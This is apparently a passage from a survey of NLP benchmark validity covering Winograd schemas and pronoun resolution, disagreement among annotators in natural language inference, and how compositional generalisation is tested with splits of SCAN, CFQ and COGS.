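Later researchers tend to choose one reading. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) describes the challenge as a hard test of coreference resolution. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) treats WinoGrande, the challenge's best-known successor, as a test of common sense and sorts its items by the type of knowledge they require, such as physical or social. Novák and colleagues (2025) objected that benchmarks of this type give too narrow a view of coreference because they mainly test common sense.

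This disagreement is about the construct, since everyone involved accepts the same items and gold labels. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks, includes a third use of Winograd schemas, an inference task called WNLI. In it, a model decides whether "The demonstrators feared violence" follows from the sentence about the permit. In 2018, systems based on the language model BERT did no better on WNLI than always giving the most common answer. Kocijan and colleagues note that the items become much easier when researchers convert them back into pronoun questions.

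### What the high scores meant for common sense

The Winograd Schema Challenge was held as a competition only once, in 2016. Six systems tried 60 pronoun problems from existing texts, meant as a warm-up for the schemas, and the best scored 58 per cent. In May 2019 a fine-tuned BERT reached 72.5 per cent on WSC273. By November, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had reached 90.1 per cent by training a similar model, RoBERTa, on WinoGrande, their set of about 44,000 crowd-written problems. In 2020 GPT-3 scored 88.3 per cent without fine-tuning. People score about 92 per cent in most studies of the original schemas.

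Kocijan and colleagues concluded that models had beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge but that common sense remained unsolved, partly because of flaws in the test items. In 37 of the 273 sentences, word association gives away the answer. For example, when a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, "roof" is much more strongly associated with "repaired" than "tree" is. In WinoGrande, a filter removed problems that a simple classifier could solve, but it often removed only one sentence of a pair. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the filtered items were missing the other half of their pair, without which there is no guarantee that a rule like "pick the nearest noun" fails.

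Better items would fix those faults, but the remaining objection is that resolving pronouns correctly doesn't show that a program has common sense. People use common sense to resolve these pronouns, and the challenge's designers assumed that programs would have to do so too. Kocijan and colleagues call this assumption a mistake. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for one narrow kind of problem. Kocijan and colleagues' argument against the test still holds, but their remarks on how little common sense language models have are about models from 2022 or earlier.

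Gevers and colleagues looked for such tricks by rewriting WinoGrande's validation items so that the blank came at the end of the sentence. All ten models they tested did worse on the rewritten items. Llama 2 70B, for example, fell from 78 to 70 per cent. They concluded that WinoGrande overstates models' reasoning and that memorised items explain little of this. But they also changed the scoring rule, which may account for part of the drop. They scored the original items by the probability the model gave to the words after each candidate, and the rewritten items by the probability it gave to the candidate itself.

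### From the hard set to the general task

If the challenge is a test of pronoun resolution, its value depends on an assumption that Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, call the challenge set assumption. A challenge set is a benchmark made of deliberately difficult cases of some task. Let $C$ be the challenge set, $D$ another dataset for the same task, and $U(\theta, C)$ the score of system $\theta$ on $C$. For any two systems $\theta$ and $\phi$, the assumption is that

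$$U(\theta, C) > U(\phi, C) \implies U(\theta, D) > U(\phi, D).$$

The formula means that whichever system is better on the hard cases is also better on the ordinary ones. In his thesis, Porada considers the objection that nobody believes anything so simple. He replies that the formula describes a habit of expecting success on hard cases to carry over to easy ones.

Porada and Cheung converted 11 datasets to one format, in which a short passage has a marked pronoun and two candidates, one of them correct. From WinoGrande, they kept only the items about people and replaced the blank with a pronoun. From annotated corpora such as OntoNotes, they took each third-person or demonstrative pronoun together with its sentence and the two sentences before it. They kept the pronoun if exactly one noun phrase in that passage was annotated as coreferring with it, and drew the wrong candidate from the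 other annotated phrases.

They compared three kinds of system:

- **Prompted language models**, mainly Llama 3.1. In the main comparison, the 70-billion-parameter version got 32 solved examples in its prompt.
- **dcoref**, an older program that applies ten hand-written filters, such as agreement in gender and number.
- **Maverick**, a leading specialised coreference system trained on OntoNotes.

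The assumption held up in the comparison with dcoref. Llama and the other language models that Porada and Cheung tried generally did better than dcoref both on Winograd-style problems and on pronouns from ordinary text. But the assumption failed in the comparison with Maverick. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column shows the two systems combined. It leaves out the eleventh dataset, which has only 80 items.

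| Dataset | Text | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | News, conversations, web | 96 | 87 | 93 |
| OntoGUM | Mixed genres | 90 | 84 | 90 |
| PreCo | English exams | 94 | 88 | 95 |
| ARRAU | News, conversations | 90 | 87 | 91 |
| GAP | Wikipedia | 88 | 77 | 91 |
| KnowRef-60K | Forum posts, altered by rules | 87 | 73 | 77 |
| DPR | Written as test items, looser rules | 78 | 82 | 85 |
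| SuperGLUE WSC | Mostly Winograd schemas | 73 | 77 | 79 |
| WSC273 | Winograd schemas | 71 | 82 | 84 |
| WinoGrande (people only) | Written by crowdworkers | 60 | 80 | 81 |

Llama scores higher on the four datasets that people wrote as tests, and Maverick scores higher on all the others. KnowRef-60K is usually grouped with the Winograd-style sets, but its examples are based on real forum posts, which may be why Maverick scores higher on it, as it does on ordinary text.

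The paper's title slightly overstates what this table shows. Llama scored 82 per cent on WSC273, well below human accuracy, so it hadn't solved the challenge set. Ordinary pronouns weren't harder for it than schemas either, since it scored 84 to 88 per cent on the four general coreference corpora. The table does refute the claim about ranking, which is the one that matters to someone choosing between systems by their Winograd scores.

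Whether the reversal is a problem depends on what one thinks the schemas test. Porada treats it as a failure of convergent validity, because two measures of pronoun resolution disagree. But someone who thinks the schemas test common sense has no reason to expect the two measures to agree, and can accept that Llama has more common sense than Maverick but is worse at resolving everyday pronouns.

### Combining the two systems

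Porada and Cheung then built an ensemble that chooses between Maverick's answer and Llama's. It first uses Maverick to count the noun phrases in the document that refer to the same entity as the pronoun. If there are more than two, the entity is probably central to the text, and the ensemble uses Maverick's answer. Otherwise it uses Llama's.

A combination that only recognised the type of dataset and handed it to the stronger system could at best match the higher of the two scores on each dataset. The ensemble beats both systems on seven of the ten datasets, so on those it must sometimes pick the right system item by item. This means the two systems make partly different mistakes, even within one dataset. Porada and Cheung conclude that datasets about the same linguistic phenomenon draw on distinct but overlapping abilities. Maverick is better at following the main characters of a text, and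 Llama is better at resolving pronouns for entities that the text rarely mentions.

The evidence for this is modest. Most of the gains are between one and three points, and only the gain on GAP is statistically significant. On OntoNotes and KnowRef-60K, the ensemble does significantly worse than Maverick alone, and Porada and Cheung have no explanation for the KnowRef-60K result.

### Other explanations for the gap

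Prompt wording affects the scores. Porada and Cheung tried four prompts from earlier papers, and the one that had the model mark up a whole passage with clusters gave erratic results. They used a more reliable question-and-answer prompt for the main comparison, but acknowledge that another prompt might help Llama on ordinary text. Giving the models the whole document instead of three sentences made little difference.

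Mention spans, the exact stretches of text that count as a mention, matter more. OntoNotes annotators would mark "a young man of large fortune from the north of England" as one mention, while another project's annotators of *Pride and Prejudice* marked only "man". One of the four prompts doesn't list the candidates, so the model has to produce the right phrase. Accuracy with that prompt was close to chance on OntoNotes, OntoGUM, PreCo and ARRAU, probably because the model couldn't predict the expected phrase. In the main comparison, both systems received the candidates' exact spans, so span conventions can't explain the gap there.

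Missing information about simple clues like gender and number is an unlikely cause of Llama's errors on ARRAU. These clues are useless in Winograd schemas by design but often decisive in ordinary text. In one ARRAU item, "If you want to wear make-up, use it sparingly", the candidates for "it" are "you" and "make-up". Porada and Cheung added sentences to the prompt that stated the candidates' properties. Accuracy was 86 per cent without these sentences, 87 with gender, 85 with number, 86 with the type of entity and 84 with the distance between mentions. It rose to 99 when they stated the correct answer in the same way, so the model could use such statements.

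Contamination could have inflated Llama's Winograd scores, since up to 30 per cent of the WSC items may be in its training data. But WinoGrande's test items are almost certainly not in that data, and Llama's lead over Maverick is largest on WinoGrande, at 20 points.

Annotation conventions are harder to rule out. The two-candidate format avoids many of the disputes between coreference guidelines, because generic nouns and phrases like "the mayor" in "Ana is the mayor" are never the item to resolve. Porada and Cheung say that they did not study the remaining differences in detail. In their results, a version of Maverick trained on PreCo scored only 71 per cent on OntoNotes, far below Llama's 87, which suggests that training data matters a great deal. Not all specialised systems beat Llama on ordinary pronouns, then, but the OntoNotes-trained Maverick did, including on PreCo, ARRAU and GAP,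 which follow other guidelines, and one such system is enough to refute the assumption.

Porada and Cheung suggest that Winograd schemas suit language models because the right candidate is the one that makes the most plausible sentence when it replaces the pronoun, and language models learn by predicting plausible text. In ordinary text, the most plausible candidate may not be the one the pronoun refers to. They did not test this explanation.

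### Later models and ambiguous pronouns

All these models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. In Novák and colleagues' 2026 shared task, fine-tuned language models nearly caught up with specialised systems, but that task isn't limited to pronouns, so it doesn't show how today's models would do on Porada and Cheung's items. Today's models may well lead on both Winograd schemas and ordinary text. Even so, the 2024 results would still be a case where the system with the better Winograd score was worse on ordinary text.

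Both kinds of item also follow the convention that every pronoun has exactly one correct referent among the candidates. But in "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", "she" could be either woman, and a careful reader would point out the ambiguity. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with those of human annotators on 962 sentences with a strongly preferred reading and 968 ambiguous ones.

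On the clear sentences, GPT-4o picked the preferred person 80 per cent of the time, counting hesitant answers, against 77 per cent for the annotators. On the ambiguous sentences, annotators agreed with one another in 9 per cent of cases, down from 22, while GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs almost as often as before, in 40 per cent of cases instead of 43. With other prompts, Shore and colleagues could get the models either to resolve the clear cases well or to flag the ambiguous ones, but not both. On a two-candidate benchmark, a model gets no credit for noticing that a pronoun is ambiguous, which some people would count as part of resolving pronouns and others as a separate skill.

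## What counts as an inference from a text

The pronoun tests forced models to name a referent even when the sentence left it open, but benchmarks of natural language inference (NLI) have a label for what a text leaves open. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, usually one sentence each. The model chooses entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, explained the task to their annotators with the example of a woman on a beach. She must be outside and can't be in her living room, but her hair may or may not be brown.

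Researchers have argued since 2005 about what "follows from" means. The answer matters outside the benchmarks because developers use NLI models in other systems, for instance to check generated summaries for hallucinations.

### Three definitions

In formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that describes meaning with logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski note that NLP researchers have rarely if ever tested systems directly against this definition, because the definition assumes that words mean the same thing in every context.

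Ido Dagan and colleagues used a looser definition when they organised the first challenge on Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE), as the task was then called. Under this definition, a premise entails a hypothesis if someone reading the premise would typically conclude, using ordinary background knowledge, that the hypothesis is most likely true. They considered the definition immature and expected others to refine it.

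A third approach replaces the labels with the probability of the hypothesis given the premise, $P(h \mid p)$. For Uncertain NLI (UNLI), published in 2020, Tongfei Chen and colleagues had annotators rate more than 60,000 pairs from the SNLI benchmark on a slider from "impossible" to "very likely".

The table applies all three definitions to four pairs. The first two are from *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2023). The last two are slightly shortened SNLI pairs from *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato, 2023), which discusses them with their UNLI ratings.

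| Premise | Hypothesis | Must it be true? | Would a typical reader conclude it? | How probable is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three boys are jumping in the leaves | Three kids are jumping in the leaves | Yes | Yes | Close to 1 |
| The woman is cutting a tomato | The woman is slicing a tomato | No | Probably | Fairly high |
| A small boy plays in a kiddie pool | The boy is cooling off in summer | No | No (4 of 5 annotators chose neutral) | 0.89 |
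| A singer performs on stage | The singer is on *American Idol* | No | No (4 of 5 annotators chose neutral) | 0.01 |

The pairs about the boy and the singer got the same votes in SNLI but are at opposite ends of UNLI's scale. A probability scale ought to separate them, since a hypothesis that the premise leaves open can be likely or unlikely. Nighojkar and colleagues, however, count this separation against UNLI, and they show that its ratings of neutral pairs cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

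Their other criticisms of UNLI, which are about measurement, are more convincing. The published dataset gives only the average of two or three ratings per pair, so a score of 0.5 can mean that the annotators chose the middle or that they chose opposite ends. Some ratings also look like errors. For example, one premise describes a woman sitting on a ledge, but the hypothesis that a man sits on a ledge has a rating of 0.88.

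### Precise guidelines or natural judgements

Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected to the RTE definition in 2005. As Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount, they wanted the organisers to specify how much world knowledge an inference may draw on, and to label different kinds of inference separately. In particular, they wanted to distinguish entailments from implicatures, which a speaker suggests without stating. A speaker who says "Some guests left" suggests that others stayed, but can add "in fact, they all did" without contradiction.

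Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that annotation should feel natural to untrained people, and that NLP should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. In the abstract of his talk *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), he described the goal as drawing conclusions "as a human would", using whatever common sense that takes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski worry that a precise definition may be impractical, but also that relying on what feels natural may leave the task with no definition at all. Both sides preferred the name "inference" to "entailment" because the task had moved away from what semanticists mean by "entailment".

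Researchers never formally settled the dispute, but the instructions for annotators moved towards Manning's position. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (Elazar, Basmov and colleagues, 2020) reports that the experts who worked on the first RTE dataset followed precise guidelines and discarded ambiguous or disputed pairs. The first three RTE challenges had only two main labels, entailment and non-entailment, so systems didn't have to distinguish claims the text contradicts from claims it leaves open.

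Crowdworkers produced the much larger SNLI in 2015 with short, loose instructions. According to *SHALA-LLM* (2026), they saw a photo caption and wrote three hypotheses, one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. MultiNLI (MNLI) followed in 2018 with the same method and more genres of text. The instructions for both datasets described neutral hypotheses with the phrase "might be correct". Those for Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a 2020 benchmark, used only "neither".

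The two wordings are similar but differ in edge cases. For example, a hypothesis that is a question is neither correct nor incorrect, but it makes little sense to say that it might be correct.

### Cutting and slicing a tomato

Kalouli and colleagues use the tomato pair to show that two labels can both be right. A logician would label it neutral, because the woman could be cutting the tomato into squares, but most people would probably label it entailment. Kalouli and colleagues argue that having annotators rate probability instead doesn't avoid the problem, because they still have to decide how strictly to take the words before judging how likely the hypothesis is.

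They came to this view while trying to correct SICK, a corpus of 9,927 pairs based on simple captions. Five logic-based programs helped them settle about two thirds of the pairs automatically, and they labeled the other 3,138 by hand over two years. Agreeing on rules resolved some recurring problems. One rule was to assume, wherever possible, that both sentences describe the same people and events. Under that rule, "A woman is walking" and "A man is walking" contradict each other, even though both can easily be true without it.

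Other problems remained regardless of the guidelines, such as whether a big wave is a huge wave, or whether someone who plays football plays soccer. Kalouli and colleagues concluded that annotators should be able to give a sentence pair one label based on strict logic and another based on common sense.

Nighojkar and colleagues object that this only shifts the difficulty to defining "strictly logical", which nobody has done. They have a point. Kalouli and colleagues say that "The man is painting" logically contradicts "The man is drawing", because he can't paint and draw the same picture at the same moment. Another logician could call the pair neutral, because neither sentence mentions a picture. Annotators therefore need guidelines on what to assume, even when they label strict inference.

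### What a majority vote hides

Every evaluation item in SNLI and MultiNLI has five labels from different annotators, and the gold label is the one that at least three of them chose. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators judge pairs like the tomato one by common sense and 40 per cent judge them strictly. The chance that entailment wins a vote among five of them is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68.$$

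Out of 100 such pairs, about 68 would get the gold label entailment and 32 would get neutral, although all of them raise the same question. A model that always applied the common-sense definition would score about 68, and one that always applied the strict definition about 32. With 100 annotators per pair, entailment would win about 97 per cent of the time, so the labels would be nearly consistent, but only because more annotators use the common-sense definition.

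Majority voting also removes some items. Suppose that all five annotators label one item neutral, while another item gets two votes for entailment, one for neutral and two for contradiction. The first item goes into the benchmark as neutral. The second has no majority, so it is marked with a dash in SNLI, and researchers normally leave such items out of training and testing. Nighojkar and colleagues describe one such pair from SNLI, about people embracing. Its label depends on whether the people face each other or one holds the other from behind. Since the premise doesn't settle this, Nighojkar and colleagues would count the pair as neutral too.

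### Fifty ratings, then a hundred labels

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement among annotators is just noise. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and the second RTE dataset, and collected 50 ratings for each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs were left, with an average of 39 ratings each.

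If raters differ only by noise, their ratings should form a single bell curve around the right answer. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several, then compared how well each predicted ten held-out ratings. Most pairs needed only one curve. For 20 per cent of pairs, the mixture had a second curve with more than a fifth of the total weight. Mixtures generally predicted the held-out ratings at least as well as single curves did.

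Some of the second curves may be artifacts of the rating slider. Ratings can pile up at its ends, and two bell curves can fit lopsided ratings better than one even if the raters broadly agree. The individual examples are stronger evidence of disagreement. Raters split over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and over whether something must be true if a person confesses to it.

In a separate experiment, raters disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 when the premise was a single word to 0.41 for a sentence and 0.56 for a whole paragraph. Long premises are also more tiring to read, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as preliminary.

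A year later, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, presented ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels per item. It includes 3,113 items from SNLI and MultiNLI on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old gold label on 25 per cent of the SNLI items and 32 per cent of the MultiNLI items. These items were chosen as hard cases, and the changes affect only about 4 per cent of the full SNLI development set and 5 per cent of the MultiNLI one.

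In one SNLI item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of 100 new annotators chose neutral. In a dataset this large, a few shifts of that size could be chance. The new annotators may also have applied a stricter definition of entailment than the original group, since they had passed an entry test that about 40 per cent of candidates failed, and their instructions reserved entailment for what is "definitely correct".

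Nie and colleagues also tested BERT, RoBERTa and similar models. Accuracy was almost perfect on items with high agreement and barely better than guessing on items with low agreement. The low scores are weak evidence of how well the models draw inferences. In one item, the annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral on whether a person gliding under a parachute is "falling to safety", so there is no majority label for a model to predict.

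### Unclear sentences and unclear tasks

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) examines why annotators disagree, using 450 MultiNLI items from ChaosNLI and 60 that had no majority in the original dataset. It identifies ten reasons in three groups: uncertainty in what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines, and annotators' habits. The table gives examples from each group, some shortened. The votes are for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

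| Group | Premise | Hypothesis | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | Sir James nods when someone calls a thing absurd | Sir James thinks it's absurd | 63, 35, 2 |
| Sentence meaning | What changed? | Nothing changed | 4, 76, 20 |
| Guidelines | Nur Jahan's father served as Mughal prime minister | Her husband served as Mughal prime minister | 24, 45, 31 |
| Guidelines | Where is art? | What is the place of virtue? | 1, 59, 40 |
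| Annotators' habits | 58 per cent of the beds lie empty | 58 per cent of the beds are empty, said the report | 97, 3, 0 |

The prime minister pair is a contradiction if both sentences are about the same term of office, and neutral if the two men could have served at different times. The guidelines didn't specify which reading to assume. In the pair about hospital beds, almost everyone overlooked the added "said the report", which doesn't strictly follow.

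The most common reason, which accounted for 29 per cent of the items in the first round of the study, was what Jiang and de Marneffe call probabilistic enrichment, as in the pair about Sir James. They list it under uncertainty in sentence meaning, but the sentence itself is clear. A nod probably signals agreement, and annotators disagree about whether "probably" is enough for entailment. The pair is neutral under the possible-worlds definition, but it is entailment under Dagan's if most readers would draw the conclusion. So at least some of these items belong with disagreements about the task. The same is true of implicatures, which Jiang and de Marneffe also list under sentence meaning, since Zaenen and Manning disagreed about how the task should treat them.

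Choosing between Zaenen's and Manning's ideas of inference doesn't help an annotator interpret a truly ambiguous sentence. In one of Kalouli and colleagues' pairs, the premise is "A person is folding a sheet" and the hypothesis is that the person is folding a piece of paper. The hypothesis follows if the sheet is paper, but the premise contradicts it if the sheet is bed linen. A guideline can prescribe one reading, as some guidelines for labelling hate speech do, but the sentence remains ambiguous to anyone who isn't following the guideline.

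Elazar and colleagues found that annotators often miss the ambiguity in a premise that leaves out an action. They collected three labels for each of 76 pairs with such premises. In one pair, the premise says that a young man "finished his case", and the hypothesis says that he "finished pleading his case". This pair was labeled entailment, contradiction and neutral. Someone who assumes a legal case will choose entailment, someone who assumes that the man finished packing a briefcase will choose contradiction, and someone who thinks of both possibilities will choose neutral. Agreement among the annotators was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 to 0.7 in earlier NLI projects.

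Elazar and colleagues think that readers settle on one interpretation and then struggle to imagine another. They suggest training annotators or letting them discuss their answers. This could help here because Elazar and colleagues consider "neutral" arguably correct. The annotators who chose another label overlooked a reading, so the disagreement is largely a flaw in measurement. Discussion would help less with the tomato pair, where two people can see all the possibilities and still disagree.

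Jiang and de Marneffe point out that a split vote can come from one uncertain inference, as with Sir James, or from several confident inferences based on different readings. Vote counts alone don't separate these two cases. Agreement can also be misleading. In another of their items, 82 of 100 annotators took a general statement about technological advances to hold for electronics, although advances in electronics are only one kind.

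### Two kinds of neutral

Nighojkar and colleagues argue that the neutral label mixes two situations that benchmarks should keep apart. In a true neutral, the annotator finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, as with the colour of the woman's hair. In a conflicting neutral, the annotator finds strong reasons for both, as with the folded sheet. No dataset they knew of recorded which of the two an annotator had in mind, so they used agreement as a stand-in. For each item they calculated

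$$A = \frac{\text{number of votes for the majority label}}{\text{total number of votes}}$$

and treated the item as low-agreement if $A$ was below a threshold, set first at 0.8 and then at 1.

Nighojkar and colleagues trained five language models, including RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on SNLI and MultiNLI data with four labels instead of three. One scheme, which earlier researchers had used, added a "disagreement" label for every low-agreement item. The other three schemes each split one standard label into a high-agreement and a low-agreement version. The "disagreement" scheme had the lowest F1 for every model at both agreement thresholds. They conclude that a catch-all label is a poor way to handle disagreement, and that splitting the neutral label has better construct validity.

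The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Splitting entailment or contradiction also gave higher scores than the catch-all label, so the experiment doesn't show that neutral in particular should be split. A classifier can also learn to separate two sets of items even if they don't reflect two kinds of neutrality. Nighojkar and colleagues found only marginal differences in length and readability between the two sets.

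The vote patterns are also a weak proxy for annotators' reasons. An item with three votes for neutral and two for entailment counts as a low-agreement neutral at either threshold, although nobody chose contradiction. The tomato pair could easily get those votes. Five careful annotators who noticed both meanings of "sheet" would all choose neutral, and the pair would look like a true neutral.

Nighojkar and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' reasons might be a better basis for the distinction. In *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Buis and colleagues (2019) had already exposed problems in both the guidelines and the task itself through an annotation experiment. They proposed that annotators explain each label and rate how difficult it was to choose. Their annotators often took opposing perspectives, but each tended to stick to one, as one would expect if they had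 different definitions in mind.

### Detecting ambiguity and predicting votes

More recent work tries to use disagreement instead of removing it by majority vote. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, propose that an NLI system first check whether a pair is ambiguous, then identify the type of ambiguity, write out the possible readings, and draw an inference from each. They focus on ambiguity because it comes from the text itself, unlike gaps in the guidelines, which better instructions can fix.

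Jayaweera and Dorr concede that no established method can distinguish the causes of disagreement. Existing detectors, including one from 2025 that uses a language model's internal representations, are trained on items that annotators disagreed about for any reason. Such a detector might well flag both the tomato and folded-sheet examples, although only the second has two readings to write out. Jayaweera and Dorr also follow Jiang and de Marneffe in counting probabilistic enrichment as ambiguity, so their scheme would attribute some disputes about the definition of inference to the sentence itself.

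Another approach is to have models predict how annotators' votes divide. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski called for this in 2019, after finding that BERT's label probabilities did not match the spread of human judgements well. *SHALA-LLM* describes a method for training large language models on ambiguous labels and uses ChaosNLI as one of its datasets.

A model can predict the amount of disagreement among annotators correctly and still get the majority wrong. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the example of a yes-or-no label that 20 per cent of people would choose, for which a model predicts 80 per cent. The variance, $p(1-p)$, is 0.16 in both cases. The paper therefore measures both how well the predicted and human variances correlate and how close the two distributions are.

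Collecting 100 human labels per item is expensive, which makes language models attractive as substitute annotators. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites 2026 work by Kulmizev and colleagues, which found that the spread of labels from language models only partly matches human disagreement, and that the mismatch varies by model. Using such labels as a benchmark's gold standard would add the models' own tendencies to the mixture of definitions.

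Even a perfect prediction of the votes would not settle the definition of inference. A model that gives the tomato pair 60 per cent entailment and 40 per cent neutral matches the annotators in the earlier calculation, but those percentages could represent a split among annotators, ambiguity in the sentence, or a 60 per cent chance that slicing was involved. Information about individual annotators could help distinguish these possibilities. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats the way each annotator explains labels as consistent enough for a model to learn. If that holds for NLI, researchers could identify the annotators who judge strictly and those who judge by common sense, and score a model against each group separately.

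## What counts as compositional generalisation

Anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat", even on first hearing it. NLP researchers call this compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of known parts. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks were poor models of the mind because they lacked it, and researchers have tested networks for it on and off since.

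People disagree about which parts a model should already know and which combinations count as new. A benchmark's makers settle both questions when they divide the items into training and test sets. Hardly anyone disputes the gold labels in the many compositional benchmarks where a program generates the items and their answers from fixed rules. These benchmarks have no annotators, who caused much of the trouble with inference benchmarks.

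Linguistic theory doesn't settle what counts as compositional generalisation. The principle of compositionality holds that the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how the syntax combines them. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) points out that this rules out nothing until someone adds a theory of syntax and a theory of meaning. Even a phrasebook that lists every sentence with its meaning satisfies the principle, if each sentence counts as a single part. The principle is also about languages, and doesn't specify what a speaker or a model has to do to be compositional.

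### Four ways to split the data

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known of these benchmarks. Its 20,910 commands use a vocabulary of 13 words, and the correct answer to each is a sequence of actions. The answer to "jump twice", for example, is JUMP JUMP. When Lake and Baroni divided the commands at random into training and test sets, their best network got 99.8 per cent of the test commands right. Other splits are much harder, and each uses a different idea of what counts as new.

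| Split | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New primitive | "jump" on its own; "walk twice", "run twice" | "jump twice" |
| New template | "jump", "around" and "right", but never "around right" | "jump around right" |
| Greater length | Commands that take up to 22 actions | "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" (25 actions) |
| Maximum compound divergence | "Who directed Inception?", "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" | "Who produced Inception?", "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" |

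The template example follows *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), which added new splits to SCAN. *Span-based Semantic Parsing for Compositional Generalization* (2020) describes a stricter procedure for GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography with matching database queries. The procedure replaces names like "New York" and "Utah" in the queries with the word STATE, then puts all items that share a template on the same side of the split.

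On the length split, Lake and Baroni's best network scored 20.8 per cent. Giving it the correct length of each answer raised the score to 60.2 per cent, so some of its errors came from ending the output at the wrong point. Whether compositional generalisation includes ending an output at the right point depends on the definition.

The last split in the table comes from Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, who wanted to replace intuitions about novelty with a number. They call the basic elements of an item atoms, such as "directed" or the pattern "Who [predicate] [entity]?", and the combinations compounds. If $p_k$ is the relative frequency of compound $k$ in training and $q_k$ its relative frequency in the test set, the compound divergence is

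$$D_C = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{0.1}\, q_k^{0.9}.$$

Suppose the test set contains only one compound. If that compound makes up half of the training data, $D_C$ is about 0.07. If it makes up 1 per cent, $D_C$ is 0.37, and if it never occurs in training, $D_C$ is 1. Because the exponent on $p_k$ is small, $D_C$ depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. Keysers and colleagues maximise $D_C$ while keeping a similar measure for atoms, with both exponents at 0.5, at or below 0.02.

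By this standard, some of the older splits are barely compositional. On CFQ, Keysers and colleagues' dataset of film questions, a template split has a compound divergence of 0.008, hardly more than a random split, even though no output pattern in its test set occurs in training. A split by output length has 0.176, and the maximum-divergence splits have about 0.70. Conversely, in SCAN's maximum-divergence splits, 26 to 32 per cent of the output patterns in the test sets also occur in training, whereas a template split has no such overlap.

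Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy falls as compound divergence rises, and concluded that divergence captures the core difficulty. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) kept one SCAN test set fixed and added new verbs and structures to the training data. Divergence rose because the training set now had many compounds that the test set lacked, but accuracy rose too. Divergence can therefore increase because the test set has more unfamiliar compounds or because the training set is more varied, and only the first makes the task harder.

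### Five interpretations of the principle

Hupkes and colleagues collected ideas about compositionality from linguistics and philosophy and turned them into five tests:

- **Systematicity** is recombining known parts and rules, as with "brown cat".
- **Productivity** is handling sequences longer than any in training.
- **Substitutivity** is giving the same answer when a synonym replaces a word.
- **Localism** is working out each smaller part first and then using only its result. In 14 − (2 + 3), for example, 5 can replace (2 + 3) without changing anything.
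- **Overgeneralisation** is applying a rule even to its exceptions, like a child who says "goed".

Length splits test productivity, and the other three splits in the table test versions of systematicity. Substitutivity, localism and overgeneralisation need other kinds of test, such as comparing a model's answers before and after a change to the input. It isn't obvious that a good model should have all five properties. Localism is controversial for natural language because context can change what a phrase means. A model that overgeneralises gets the exceptions wrong, although Hupkes and colleagues take those errors as evidence that it has learned the rule.

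Systematicity comes in degrees. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, apply Robert Hadley's 1994 scale. At the weak end, a model handles new combinations only if each word stays in a grammatical position where it occurred in training. At the strong end, it also handles words in new positions. Vegner and colleagues suspect that SCAN's random split tests only the weak kind. They add that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about mental representations, whereas benchmarks test behaviour, so someone who accepts the argument could still ask how a model got a perfect score.

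### One COGS score for 21 kinds of generalisation

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests many kinds of systematic gaps between training and test data, using more natural English. A model translates sentences into logical formulas. In training, "hedgehog" is always a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but in the test set it is an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". There are 21 such cases with 1,000 test items each. Eighteen are lexical, meaning that a known word appears in a new role or construction. The other three are structural. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training but as subjects in the test set. The other two involve deeper nesting than in training.

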